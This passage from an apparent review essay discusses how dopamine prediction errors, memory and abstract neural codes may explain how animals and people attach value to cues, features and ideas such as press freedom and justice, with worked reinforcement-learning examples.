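*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identifies such a signal in the tail of the striatum, where other experiments found dopamine responses to threat. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other side if they were mostly high. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, as expected if the sound came to predict the movement. When the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same movement grew again. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected changed dopamine in the lower striatum but had no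 significant effect on the response in the tail.

When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, mice learned the task more slowly and never became as good at it. Action prediction errors cannot be enough on their own, because they would strengthen wrong responses as readily as right ones. In the researchers' model, reward prediction errors first make the correct action more common, and action prediction errors then make it persist.

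Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) arrive at a similar division in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. They trained two artificial neural networks together. One learned to get rewards, and the other learned a simpler summary of what the first one usually did. In a navigation task with two goals, the simpler network learned to ignore the cue that showed which goal to go to. When it acted alone, it always went to the goal that had come up more often in training. Some patients with frontal damage similarly walk to familiar places instead of the one they have been asked to find. The simpler network has habits without having values, so habits in people and animals need not be evidence of cached values.

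### How to tell which one a concept uses

These findings allow several explanations for why someone acts on an idea. Suppose a man supports press freedom and shares every post about it that he sees. He may work out the value of press freedom from his belief that it reduces corruption. The idea may instead have a stored value, built up over years of agreeable conversations. Or he may share the posts out of habit when they appear on his phone.

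The closest thing to a devaluation test would be to give him convincing evidence that press freedom does not reduce corruption, while making sure that nothing pleasant or unpleasant happens to him in connection with the idea. The explanations then predict different results:

| What drives the sharing | His liking for the idea | Sharing posts as usual | Supporting it in a new way, such as by donating |
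|---|---|---|---|
| Value computed from consequences | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stored value of the idea | Stays the same | Continues | Still appeals to him |
| Habit of sharing | May fall or stay the same | Continues | Gets no help from the habit |

The new form of support helps distinguish a stored value from a habit, which continued sharing alone cannot do. A value attached to the idea should make many different actions attractive, including ones he has never tried, whereas a habit is tied to a particular action in a particular setting. Moving the share button would therefore disrupt a habit of sharing without changing the value attached to the idea.

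People's existing beliefs make this test hard to interpret. He may not trust the evidence, or he may expect press freedom to do other good things. In either case, even a computed value would hardly change. Asking him how much he likes the idea may also prompt him to think about its consequences when he normally wouldn't. Researchers could reduce these problems by teaching people an invented idea, so that they control both what it leads to and how often it has been paired with a reward. They could also compare hurried choices with unhurried ones.

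Researchers could also vary the evidence they give people. Suppose people like press freedom less after learning that corruption does less harm than they had thought, but not after learning that press freedom fails to reduce corruption. They are then probably using stored predictions of what press freedom leads to, as in a successor representation.

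## How value passes between things that were never rewarded together

Someone may warm to a politician who has never done anything for her because a friend she trusts introduced him at a meeting. The friend already had value for her, and learning can pass some of that value to the politician. The link can also form before either thing has value. She may know for years that her neighbour runs a small charity without caring about either, and then think better of the charity after the neighbour nurses her through an illness. To do that, she must have stored the link between the neighbour and the charity before it had anything to do with reward. Cached values can explain her liking for the politician, but they don't easily explain her change of mind about the charity.

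### Second-order conditioning

Once an animal has learned to expect food after a tone, it can start to respond to a light that comes before the tone, even if food never follows the light. This is called second-order conditioning, and temporal-difference learning can explain it.

Suppose a cue Y has a value of 0.8 because food has usually followed it. A new cue, X, now comes before Y, and no food follows. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2, the error when Y appears is:

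δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72

X therefore gains 0.2 × 0.72, or 0.144, at the first pairing, although the animal got no food on that trial.

The same trial lowers the value of Y, because the animal expected food after Y and got none. The error is −0.8 and Y's value drops to 0.64, so Y has less value to pass on at the next pairing. The table compares this with a version in which the experimenter restores Y's value to 0.8 between pairings by presenting Y with food.

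| Pairings so far | Value of Y without extra food | Value of X without extra food | Value of X if Y is restored to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Without the extra food, X's value peaks at about 0.29 and then falls, because Y's value is by then too low to sustain it. An experimenter who tested X only after twenty pairings might conclude that it had never gained value. With the extra food, X's value approaches 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A third cue that came before X could then reach 0.65, but it would lose its value if X did.

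X's cached value also fades only if X appears again, so it doesn't change if Y stops leading to food while X is absent. Likewise, if the politician's appeal to the woman is a cached value, it won't change when she discovers that her friend is a fraud, at least until she next sees the friend and the politician together.

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like something after seeing it with something they already like. As in this case, one of the two items has value before they are paired.

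### Sensory preconditioning

In sensory preconditioning, the animal learns that Y follows X before either has any value. The experimenter presents X and then Y several times without food. Next, the animal learns that food follows Y. Rats trained this way look for food when they later hear X alone.

Simple temporal-difference learning cannot produce this behaviour. When X and Y first appear together, both have a value of 0, so the error is:

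δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

X gains no value, however often the pairing occurs. When food later raises Y's value to 0.8, X is absent and its inputs are inactive, so its value doesn't change. X should therefore have a value of 0 at the test.

The rat must have stored the fact that Y follows X, and it could use this fact at two different times. It could wait until the test, recall that X leads to Y and Y leads to food, and infer from this model that X has a value of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Or it could use the fact before the test. Y might bring X to mind while the rat is eating, so that the representation of X is active when the prediction error occurs. The rat's brain might also replay the sequence from X to Y after Y has gained its value. One replay would add 0.144 to the value of X, the same amount that a real pairing adds in second-order conditioning, and X would end up with its own cached value.

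If X had a cached value, rats should work to hear it, as they will for a cue that has come directly before food. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports that they do not. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rats' response to a preconditioned cue depends on whether they still want the food. Both results count against a cached value. They do not establish that the rats make the whole inference at the test, because a rat that thought of X while eating might have linked X to that particular food.

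### Inference and the orbitofrontal cortex

If inferring a value and reading out a stored (cached) one are different processes, it should be possible to disrupt one without the other. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, did this by inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. The rats could still respond to a cue that had come directly before food, but could no longer use what they had learned in the first stage to respond to the cue that had preceded that one. They also needed the orbitofrontal cortex to learn from an inferred value, but not from a cached one.

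Jones and colleagues argue from this result that the orbitofrontal cortex gives access to a model of the environment from which the animal can compute value. Some researchers have concluded from the region's activity that it represents economic value wherever the value comes from, but a region that simply represented value should have mattered for both cues.

Later experiments examined the first stage, when there was no value to represent. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* (Sadacca, Wied and colleagues, 2018) reports that orbitofrontal neurons in rats came to signal the pairings of neutral cues before any reward. By the end of training, the same region responded strongly to predictions of reward. Hart and colleagues then used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex during the neutral pairings, which completely eliminated the later response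 to the preconditioned cue, according to the review *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning*. The review describes similar effects from disrupting two other cortical regions that connect with the hippocampus, so the orbitofrontal cortex is one part of a larger network.

People seem to use a similar network. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* describes an fMRI experiment in which people learned pairs of neutral cues, and then learned which of the second cues led to a reward. Both the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex came to represent the links between the neutral cues. When participants later saw the first cue of a pair, activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about the second cue and its associated reward. The activity of the two regions also became more closely coupled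 on these trials. Participants would not have needed to represent the second cue if they had been reading out a stored value for the first.

### Dopamine and neutral events

Learning that one neutral event follows another might depend on a teaching signal of its own. In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine could provide it, by combining sensory preconditioning with blocking:

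1. Rats learned that cue A came before cue Y. There was no food.
2. The researchers added a new cue, X, so that A and X appeared together before Y. On these trials, they used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for two seconds as Y began.
3. On other trials, they added a different new cue, W, to A. They stimulated the neurons two to three minutes after these trials ended.
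4. Over four days, the rats learned that sugar pellets followed Y.
5. The researchers presented X and W alone, without food.

The rats seldom went to the food cup when they heard or saw W, because A already predicted Y and this had blocked learning about W. Blocking therefore occurs even when nothing in the situation has value, which suggests that animals learn links between neutral events from prediction errors and not just from closeness in time. Stimulating dopamine neurons as Y began removed the block. The 18 rats with light-sensitive dopamine neurons went to the cup more often for X than for W, while 19 comparison rats responded similarly to both cues.

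Sharpe's team tested whether dopamine had simply raised the cached value of X. In the standard temporal-difference account, a burst of dopamine just after X is a positive error that should raise this value directly, which alone might have sent the rats to the food cup. The team therefore made the pellets unattractive to some of the rats. Five rats felt sick straight after eating them, and another five ate them about six hours after feeling sick. The first group then responded less to X, whereas a cached value should have stayed the same when the pellets became unattractive.

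Groups of five are very small, but *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* supports the conclusion with later experiments that measured value separately to rule out hidden value learning.

Sharpe's group also tested whether dopamine normally contributes to this learning. In 17 rats, they suppressed dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds around the change from one neutral cue to the next. These rats later responded less to the first cue of that pair than to the first cue of a pair learned without suppression. The 24 comparison rats showed no such difference.

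Neither experiment reproduced natural dopamine activity very closely. The artificial burst lasted longer than a normal response to reward, and dopamine neurons respond more weakly to neutral events than to unexpected rewards. The results also don't show whether dopamine signals errors about neutral events or only has to be present for learning to happen.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release throughout sensory preconditioning. They played two pairs of sounds to 14 rats, each pair 12 times. At first, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum rose at the start of every sound. These responses shrank as the sounds became familiar, but they shrank faster and further for the second sound in each pair, which the rats could predict.

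Two further experiments showed that familiarity alone cannot explain that difference. In five rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds after training. The accumbens response to the sounds that had come second had almost disappeared by then, but it returned on the first reversed trial. In another six rats, they swapped the second sounds between the two pairs, so each sound was familiar and came in its usual position but with the wrong partner. Dopamine rose again, this time over one to three seconds. The rats must have expected a particular sound, not just any sound.

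When food later followed one of the sounds, dopamine at the same recording sites also showed ordinary reward prediction errors. Both kinds of signal were weaker and slower to change in the dorsomedial striatum than in the accumbens.

In the final test, six rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex spent more time at the food port during the sound that led indirectly to food than during the comparison sound, but dopamine in their nucleus accumbens rose by about the same amount for both. In eight rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex, the dopamine response to the sound that led indirectly to food was smaller than in the other rats, while responses to the other sounds hardly differed. Costa and colleagues take this to mean that part of the normal response reflected inferred value, and that responses of the same size can have different causes.

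This evidence is indirect, since the normal rats alone showed no sign of it. The researchers also left out seven rats that did not clearly distinguish the rewarded sound from the unrewarded one. Earlier recordings of dopamine neurons give clearer support. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes an experiment in which these neurons responded to a cue that predicted reward only through its link with another cue. Costa and colleagues suggest that the two measures may disagree because processes within the striatum can alter dopamine release independently of midbrain firing.

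### The dispute about what dopamine teaches

In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) argue that researchers have repeatedly confirmed that dopamine follows errors in predicting value, but have seldom tested the assumption that it plays no part in learning anything else. After reviewing experiments in rats and people that did test it, Kahnt and Schoenbaum conclude that brief changes in dopamine provide a much richer signal than a single total of value.

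Other researchers want to revise the standard account without giving it up. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) accept that the account's original form is probably too simple and try to reconcile it with findings that seem to conflict with it. The Transmitter reports a similar split among researchers. Nathaniel Daw is among those who think the account needs adjusting, while Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt University is among those who doubt it more deeply.

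One possible adjustment is that neutral cues have value after all. A new sound might have value because it could carry information, or the rats might have learned before the experiment that sounds often come before food. Costa and colleagues reply that rats do not work to hear preconditioned cues. They add that if the sounds had been rewarding in themselves, dopamine responses to the unpredicted ones should have grown with training, as responses to a food cue do, but they shrank. The responses would also shrink if the sounds lost value as they became familiar, but that would not explain why dopamine rose again when familiar sounds were paired differently.

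Some researchers propose that different dopamine neurons carry prediction errors for different features of reward. If so, dopamine neurons should respond when an expected food arrives in an unexpected flavour, but the proposal does not explain prediction errors about sounds unrelated to reward.

A learner with a successor representation would have such errors, because it learns which states to expect. Ignoring later events, each presentation of X changes M(X, Y), the prediction that Y will follow, by

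ΔM(X, Y) = α(y − M(X, Y))

Here y is 1 if Y follows and 0 if it does not. The first time Y follows X, the error is 1, although neither cue has any value. After twelve pairings with α at 0.2, M(X, Y) is about 0.93, so X predicts Y almost fully. If Y later gains a value of 0.8, X immediately has a value of 0.93 × 0.8, or about 0.74. This works only if the learner treats food as a property of Y. If food is a separate state that comes after Y, the learner has never recorded that X leads to food, and X has no value until the learner replays the sequence or reasons through it.

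Costa and colleagues think that a fully model-based process, or a mixture that includes something like a successor representation, fits their results much better than the standard account. Salience remains an alternative explanation, because an unexpected sound attracts more attention than an expected one, and attention could help the animal learn. Costa and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with this, but point out that salience in this broad sense also depends on errors in predicting events.

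The dispute matters for ideas because many useful facts bring no pleasure or pain when people learn them. Someone may read that a law protects journalists' sources long before she cares about journalism. If dopamine helps store links between neutral things in people as it does in rats, it could contribute to the value she later gives that law, even if it never marked the law as good. No experiment has tested this with abstract ideas.

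### How memory spreads preference in people

In *Generalization of value in reinforcement learning by humans*, Wimmer, Daw and Shohamy (2012) note that basic reinforcement learning does not explain how knowledge of relations between things guides choice. The hippocampus is a plausible contributor to this process because it links memories of things that occurred together.

In another 2012 experiment, Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy tested whether a reward for one thing can make people prefer something they associate with it. Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions* describes how 28 people did three tasks in a scanner. They first saw pairs of pictures. They then received money with some of the pictures, but not with the pictures those had been paired with. Finally, they chose between pictures that had never come with money.

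People tended to choose pictures whose partners had earned them money. In the scans, activity in the hippocampus, reactivation of the memory of the partner, and closer coupling between memory and reward regions all predicted this bias. Wimmer and Shohamy concluded that the reward had activated an existing network of memories and spread value to the other items in it. On this explanation, people already had a preference when they came to choose, so they did not need to work one out.

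This differs from the rat experiments, in which preconditioned cues did not seem to acquire value of their own. Both findings could be right, because a brain that has stored a link can use it either when the reward arrives or later, when it has to choose. The woman in the earlier example might have thought of the charity while her neighbour was nursing her, so that it gained value then. Or she might think of her neighbour only when someone asks her to donate. If the two later quarrel, she should go on liking the charity for a while in the first case, but her liking should drop at once in the second.

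The scans cannot show that reactivation caused the preference. For example, people may have remembered some pairs better than others, and better memory could have produced both more reactivation and more bias. Researchers would have to disrupt the reactivation to find out. Medical Xpress' *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (2012) reports two suggestions that the experiment did not test: that companies could exploit the effect by giving a new product the colours of a popular old one, and that racism could stem partly from unconscious associations of this kind.

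### Learning from imagined events

Value can also spread through imagined events. Earlier experiments found that people's liking for a place changed after they imagined running into someone they loved there. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this kind of learning follows the prediction error rule.

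Each of 49 volunteers listed people they knew and rated how much they liked them. From each list, the researchers picked six people the volunteer felt neutral about. Two became "high-reward" people, two became "low-reward" people, and the other two did not appear in the task and served as a baseline.

On each of 96 trials in the scanner, the volunteer saw one high-reward and one low-reward name and chose the person whose imagined meeting was likely to be more pleasant. The volunteer then read a one-sentence scene, imagined it for eight seconds, and rated its pleasantness. For example, an acquaintance called Sally might send birthday wishes or return a borrowed bike broken. The scenes were pleasant on 80% of trials with high-reward people and 30% of trials with low-reward people, and otherwise neutral or unpleasant.

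The researchers modelled the choices by using the Rescorla-Wagner rule to update the chosen person's value. Each person's value starts at 0.5, and a scene counts as a reward of 1 if the volunteer found it pleasant and 0 if not. With α at 0.2, one pleasant scene would raise Sally's value to 0.6 and a second to 0.68. If the volunteer rates the scenes as intended, the values settle around 0.8 for high-reward people and 0.3 for low-reward people. This model best explained the choices of 32 volunteers. A model in which people tended to repeat earlier choices was best for 11, and a combination of the two was best for the remaining six.

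Volunteers came to choose the high-reward people more often, and ratings after the task showed that their liking for these people had risen compared with the baseline people. Liking for the low-reward people had not changed reliably. The ratings are better evidence of liking than the choices, since the task was to pick whoever would bring a pleasant scene. Volunteers who chose the high-reward people more often also tended to show a larger rise in liking (correlation 0.40).

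Activity in the lower striatum followed the model's prediction errors while people imagined the scenes. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people think about others, had different activity patterns for different acquaintances. Its activity during the choice rose with the chosen person's current value. Activity in the two regions was more strongly correlated when the prediction error was larger. Dabas and colleagues suggest that the striatum updates what the cortex represents about each person, but a correlation between blood-flow signals cannot show which region influenced the other.

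Two findings suggest that imagining the scenes mattered, although the volunteers might have learned just from reading the sentences. A response lasting the whole eight seconds fitted the striatal signal better than a brief response to the sentence did. Among scenes with high-reward people, the ones that seemed more vivid, judging by brain activity, also received more strongly positive or negative ratings. Comparing the volunteers with people who read the sentences without imagining anything would test this more directly.

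The blood flow signal in the striatum resembled a prediction error, but the experiment didn't measure dopamine, and the recordings from the investment game showed that blood flow and dopamine can change in opposite directions. The finding is therefore good evidence that a prediction error rule describes this learning, but much weaker evidence that dopamine drives it.

The volunteers liked birthday wishes and disliked broken bikes before the experiment began. Imagining these events with particular people passed some of that existing value to those people. Each scene linked a person to only one event, so the result cannot establish that valence passes along a whole train of thought.

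In most of the scenes, the acquaintance did not cause the event, but people still came to like acquaintances who appeared in pleasant scenes. Dabas and colleagues expect that learning might be stronger, or different in kind, if the acquaintance had clearly intended the event.

By the same process, someone who keeps imagining unpleasant meetings with a colleague might come to dislike him even though he has done nothing, with no real meeting to correct the impression. In the experiment, though, liking for the low-reward people did not fall. This may be because many of the scenes involving them were neutral or pleasant, participants imagined those scenes less vividly, and earlier work suggests that repeatedly imagining anything can make it slightly more likeable. Dabas and colleagues think that more negative scenes might reduce liking.

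## How value attaches to abstract features and categories

People rarely meet exactly the same situation twice. Someone who follows the news reads different stories every day, so a value attached to yesterday's story as a whole would not help her judge today's. To use what she has learned, she needs to store values for features the stories share, such as the topic of press freedom.

Learners can hardly avoid attaching value to features, because there are so many possible situations. If situations can differ in 20 ways, with two possibilities for each, there are more than a million of them, and a learner that stored a separate value for each would have to experience them all. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* gives the example of a child learning which fruits she likes. Trying every kind would take her a long time, and she would have no stored value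 for the first green, mushy avocado she came across. If she has learned about green fruit and mushy fruit separately, she can at least guess whether she will like it.

### Adding up the values of features

A simple way to do this is to give each feature a weight and add up the weights of the features that are present:

V(x) = w · φ(x)

Here x is the situation, φ(x) is a list of numbers for how strongly each feature is present, and w is the list of weights. The dot means that the learner multiplies each feature's number by its weight and adds the results. After the outcome, it updates the weights:

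w ← w + α × error × φ(x)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to features instead of lights and tones. A feature can be anything the learner can represent, including something abstract.

Suppose a woman reads that a newspaper exposed a polluting factory and that the river is now clean. The active features are press freedom, with a weight of 0.5, and the newspaper's owner, whom she has never heard of, with a weight of 0. The story's value is therefore 0.5. If the good news counts as an outcome of 1, the error is 0.5, and with α at 0.2 each weight rises by 0.1, to 0.6 for press freedom and 0.1 for the owner.

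The next week, she reads that a magazine in another country has won the right to publish. She has never had a good experience connected with this magazine, but the story starts with a value of 0.6 because press freedom is one of its features. The same equation that produces this generalisation can also produce misplaced credit. The same update made her like the newspaper's owner slightly more, even though he may have had nothing to do with the river.

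Further experience corrects the mistake only if one feature sometimes appears without the other. If the owner appears in every good story about press freedom, the weights settle at 0.75 and 0.25, because they add up to 1 and leave no error to change them. If she also reads equally good stories about press freedom in which he does not appear, the weight for press freedom moves towards 1 and his moves back towards 0.

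Adding up weights doesn't work when value depends on how features combine. Salt improves soup but ruins coffee, and "the end of press freedom" is bad news to the woman even though she likes press freedom. A learner can add a separate feature for each important combination, but if it adds too many, it again has too much to learn.

### Credit for the wrong feature

People give credit to features that don't predict reward, even when they know those features are irrelevant. In *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, people chose cards by pressing keys. Only the pictures on the cards predicted the chance of winning money, but people were still more likely to press the same key again after a win than after a loss. Shahar, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations*, found that the strength of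 this kind of effect was closely related to how much people used model-based strategies.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports that the effect persisted after detailed instructions, a comprehension quiz and long practice, even though it cost people money. It was stronger in people with less working memory, and it occurred with features other than the position of a key. The woman may therefore come to like the newspaper's owner a little even if she knows he did nothing for the river, though nobody has tested this with anything like a news story.

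Attention can reduce the credit given to the wrong feature. The model in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* multiplies each feature's weight by the attention that kind of feature receives. Suppose the woman gives 0.9 of her attention to press freedom and 0.1 to the owner, and that attention affects learning in the same way. The story's value is then 0.45 and the error is 0.55. The weight for press freedom rises to 0.599, almost as much as before, while the owner's rises to only 0.011.

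Some neurons in monkeys seem to carry prediction errors about particular features. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* describes such neurons in four connected areas of the frontal lobe and striatum. These prediction errors most often concerned the kind of feature that determined the reward. They appeared shortly after more general prediction errors, so the brain may register that an outcome was better than expected before it identifies the feature responsible.

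### How people find the features that matter

Attention helps only if it goes to the right features, which a learner first has to identify. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) studied how people do this. Thirty-three people in a scanner learned which of two fruits each Pac-Man-like character preferred. The characters were red or green, had horizontal or vertical stripes, and faced left or right.

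In each block of trials, only two of these features mattered, and the researchers did not say which. For example, red characters with vertical stripes might prefer one fruit while all other characters preferred the second fruit. A block ended once the person had made 8 to 12 correct choices in a row, or after 80 trials. People earned more if they learned faster.

Participants could learn what each of the eight characters preferred, or they could ignore the irrelevant feature and learn only the four combinations of the other features. The researchers fitted a model of each strategy to the choices in every block, and the four-combination model fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks (47%). Most people seemed to learn about all eight characters in their first block but to use the four combinations by their last.

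This measure of abstraction has some weaknesses. The four-combination model starts with the right two features, so it can't explain how people found them. Cortese and colleagues also tried a model that learns about every pair of features in parallel and relies most on whichever pair has recently produced the smallest prediction errors, but the simpler models often described people's choices better. The measure also can't easily separate abstraction from fast learning, because people can finish a block quickly only if they ignore the irrelevant feature.

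The scans linked the useful features to value. The vmPFC, which tracks the value of many kinds of things on a common scale, was more active when a character appeared if the person's expectation of reward was high. Its activity was also more closely coupled with activity in the visual cortex at these times. People with a larger increase in coupling learned faster, but the relation between coupling and abstraction was not statistically significant.

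The vmPFC was more active in blocks where people used the four combinations, while the hippocampus was about equally active in both kinds of block. The researchers could identify features such as a character's colour more accurately from activity in either region when people used the four combinations. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations in each region, a moderate effect.

The researchers tested whether value can cause people to use a feature by rewarding a pattern of brain activity. Twenty-two of the original participants returned for two training sessions in the scanner, where they tried to make a disc on a screen grow and earned money when it did. They did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature of the characters, such as a particular colour. Afterwards, they each did 16 new blocks of the fruit task outside the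 scanner.

The four-combination model fitted better in 70% of blocks where the rewarded feature mattered (123 of 176) and in 51% of blocks where that feature was irrelevant (90 of 176). Compared with the later blocks of their first session, people used abstraction more when the rewarded feature mattered and about as much when it did not.

This is the best evidence here that reward can influence which features people learn from. But everyone in the second experiment earned money for producing the pattern, so practice alone could have had the same effect. The money may also have drawn attention to the feature without making it valuable. Cortese and colleagues think attention alone probably doesn't explain the result, partly because people didn't know what they were being rewarded for, but people can attend to something without realising it. The researchers did not test whether anyone came to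 like red or vertical stripes. They describe the experiment as involving one of the lowest levels of abstraction, although they expect the brain to use a similar method at higher levels.

### What makes a neural code abstract

Neuroscientists call a neural code abstract if a rule for decoding it in some conditions also works in others. For example, a neuron might fire faster in the second of a task's two contexts, whether or not a reward is coming. A researcher could then learn the rule "fast firing means the second context" from rewarded trials alone, and it would also work on unrewarded trials.

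Now suppose that neuron B fires faster in the second context only on rewarded trials, and neuron C does so only on unrewarded ones. Together, they still reveal the context. But the code is not abstract, because someone who learned to identify the context from rewarded trials alone would rely on B and ignore C, and would do no better than chance on unrewarded trials.

This difference matters for value because V(x) = w · φ(x) is the same kind of rule, a weighted sum of activity. If the brain has an abstract code for freedom, the weights it learned from stories about newspapers will also give a value to a story about a prisoner going home. If it represents the two kinds of freedom with unrelated patterns, it must learn the second value separately.

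In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for abstract codes in the brains of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response to every image reversed between two contexts, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. In each context, correct responses to two of the four images earned a drink.

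After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then did better than chance on the other images, which they had not yet seen in the new context. They must have inferred that the correct responses to those images had reversed too.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They trained a program to identify the context from neural activity in some kinds of trial, then tested it on other kinds. Just before an image appeared, the code for context was abstract in all three areas, meaning that the program could identify the context in kinds of trial it had not trained on. After the image appeared, the program could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time when trained on every kind of trial, but it did no better than chance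 on kinds it had not trained on. A brain area can therefore contain information about a category without representing it in a form that generalises.

The abstract code may help monkeys choose correctly. When they made mistakes, the program's accuracy on new kinds of trial was 11 percentage points lower for the hippocampus and about 7 points lower for each frontal area. The accuracy of ordinary decoding, which trains on every kind of trial, did not fall reliably, but its average drops were 5 to 7 points, with much more uncertainty. The results therefore don't clearly show that mistakes are related specifically to the abstract form of the code. Bernardi and colleagues also note that the monkeys could have solved the task by memorising sequences of trials, without representing the context.

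These monkeys already knew the task well, so the recordings could not show how the abstract code developed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from monkeys that learned a rule from scratch. At first, the prefrontal cortex represented many mixtures of features, including irrelevant ones. As the monkeys learned, its activity came to reflect mainly the rule. The code became abstract when the monkeys extended the rule to new stimuli, which suggests that varied examples help produce it.

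### Hidden contexts in people

In 2024, Hristos Courellis and colleagues published a similar experiment with 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. According to the team's summary, *The shape of our thoughts*, patients learned whether to press left or right for each picture and whether a correct answer would earn 5 or 25 cents. The correct response and the reward both depended on a context that the patients could not see directly. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas as patients learned at their own pace.

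When patients could infer the new rules after a switch, their hippocampus had an abstract code for the context. The team did not find one when patients failed to make the inference, or in the other areas they recorded from. The monkeys also had abstract codes in frontal areas, which may be because they had trained for much longer or because the two experiments recorded from partly different frontal areas.

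In some sessions, patients worked out the rules by trial and error, and in others the researchers explained them. Both methods produced similar abstract codes in the hippocampus. Ueli Rutishauser, one of the researchers, points out in *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, that people use verbal instruction to learn about things they have never experienced. This matters for ideas such as press freedom, which most people learn about mainly from what others say and write. But learning to recognise a category from an explanation does not necessarily make someone like it.

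### How a hidden context changes value signals

The recordings from monkeys and people can't show that the hippocampus is needed for this kind of inference. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is needed by destroying hippocampal neurons in mice, in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*. The mice chose between two levers. One gave sugar water 70% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities swapped after the mouse had chosen the better lever 10 to 32 times.

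The mice in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' two-step task seemed to infer which of two contexts they were in, rather than learn a separate value for each lever. Inference described their choices better, and it also fitted dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, which depended on what had recently happened at the other lever.

When the researchers destroyed neurons in the ventral hippocampus of trained mice, the animals made fewer choices consistent with inference and more consistent with separate values. In other mice, they damaged only one side of the brain. Behaviour did not change, but dopamine on that side then showed almost no effect of the inferred context. The hippocampus therefore helps to determine what counts as better or worse than expected.

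The team also recorded 592 neurons in the same region in three mice. They trained a program to identify the context using only trials on which the mouse chose the better lever, and tested it on trials on which the mouse chose the worse one. The better lever in one context is the worse lever in the other, so a program that had only learned to tell left from right would get every test trial wrong. The program scored well above chance.

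The mouse experiment gives stronger causal evidence than the others, but it can't show that the mice needed the neurons' code for context to be abstract, because the damage removed everything these neurons do. Mishchanchuk and colleagues also note that a learner that lowers one lever's value whenever the other is rewarded can behave much as if it were inferring the context. They compared several models of this kind with the mice's choices, and an inference model still fitted best.

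### From hidden contexts to justice

A fair trial and an equal division of a cake are both just but look nothing alike, so people have to work out what connects them. Explanations help them do this. Recognising that something is unjust changes what people expect to happen next, as a change of context did for the mice.

But in the animal experiments, neither context was more rewarding than the other. In each context, two of the four images earned the monkeys a drink, and the mice always had one good lever and one bad one. The animals had no reason to prefer either context, whereas most people prefer justice to injustice. The experiments show that brains can form abstract categories and use them to predict reward, but not that a category can itself become good or bad.

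The technical meaning of "abstract" also differs from the everyday one. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, found neural codes that generalise across where people are and where they are looking, though neither is an abstract concept like justice. Conversely, someone might represent justice in court and fairness between friends with unrelated patterns of activity. A good experience with one would then do little to raise the value of the other, even though the person uses similar words for both.

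The tasks were also much simpler than learning what justice is. They had two contexts, and every response was either right or wrong. Children learn about justice over many years, largely through conversation, and from cases that adults disagree about. They may not find out whether a judgement was right until much later, or at all. Much of the feedback comes from other people's reactions, so a child could easily attach value to whatever her parents happen to approve of.

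Some neurons in the human hippocampus and nearby areas, called concept cells, respond to a particular person or thing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) note that these cells seem to respond in the same way in different contexts. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells that responded to a particular noun became active again when people read a pronoun that referred to it. Language can therefore activate a concept without naming it, and while the concept is active, a prediction error could change its value. These findings do not establish that "justice" has concept cells, since a concept with so many different instances may depend on a much more widespread pattern of neural activity.

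Researchers could test whether value attaches to an abstract category by teaching people an invented one, such as exchanges in which whoever went without last time chooses first. Participants would earn money when they saw examples of the category that involved sharing food, but not when they saw food shared in other ways. They would then rate new examples that involved dividing up chores. A second group would get the same rewards for the same scenes without learning the category. If only the first group preferred chores divided this way, the value would have spread through the category rather than through the food or the pictures. The researchers would also need to check that participants didn't like the arrangement just because they judged it fair and already valued fairness.

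## How people make an arbitrary goal rewarding

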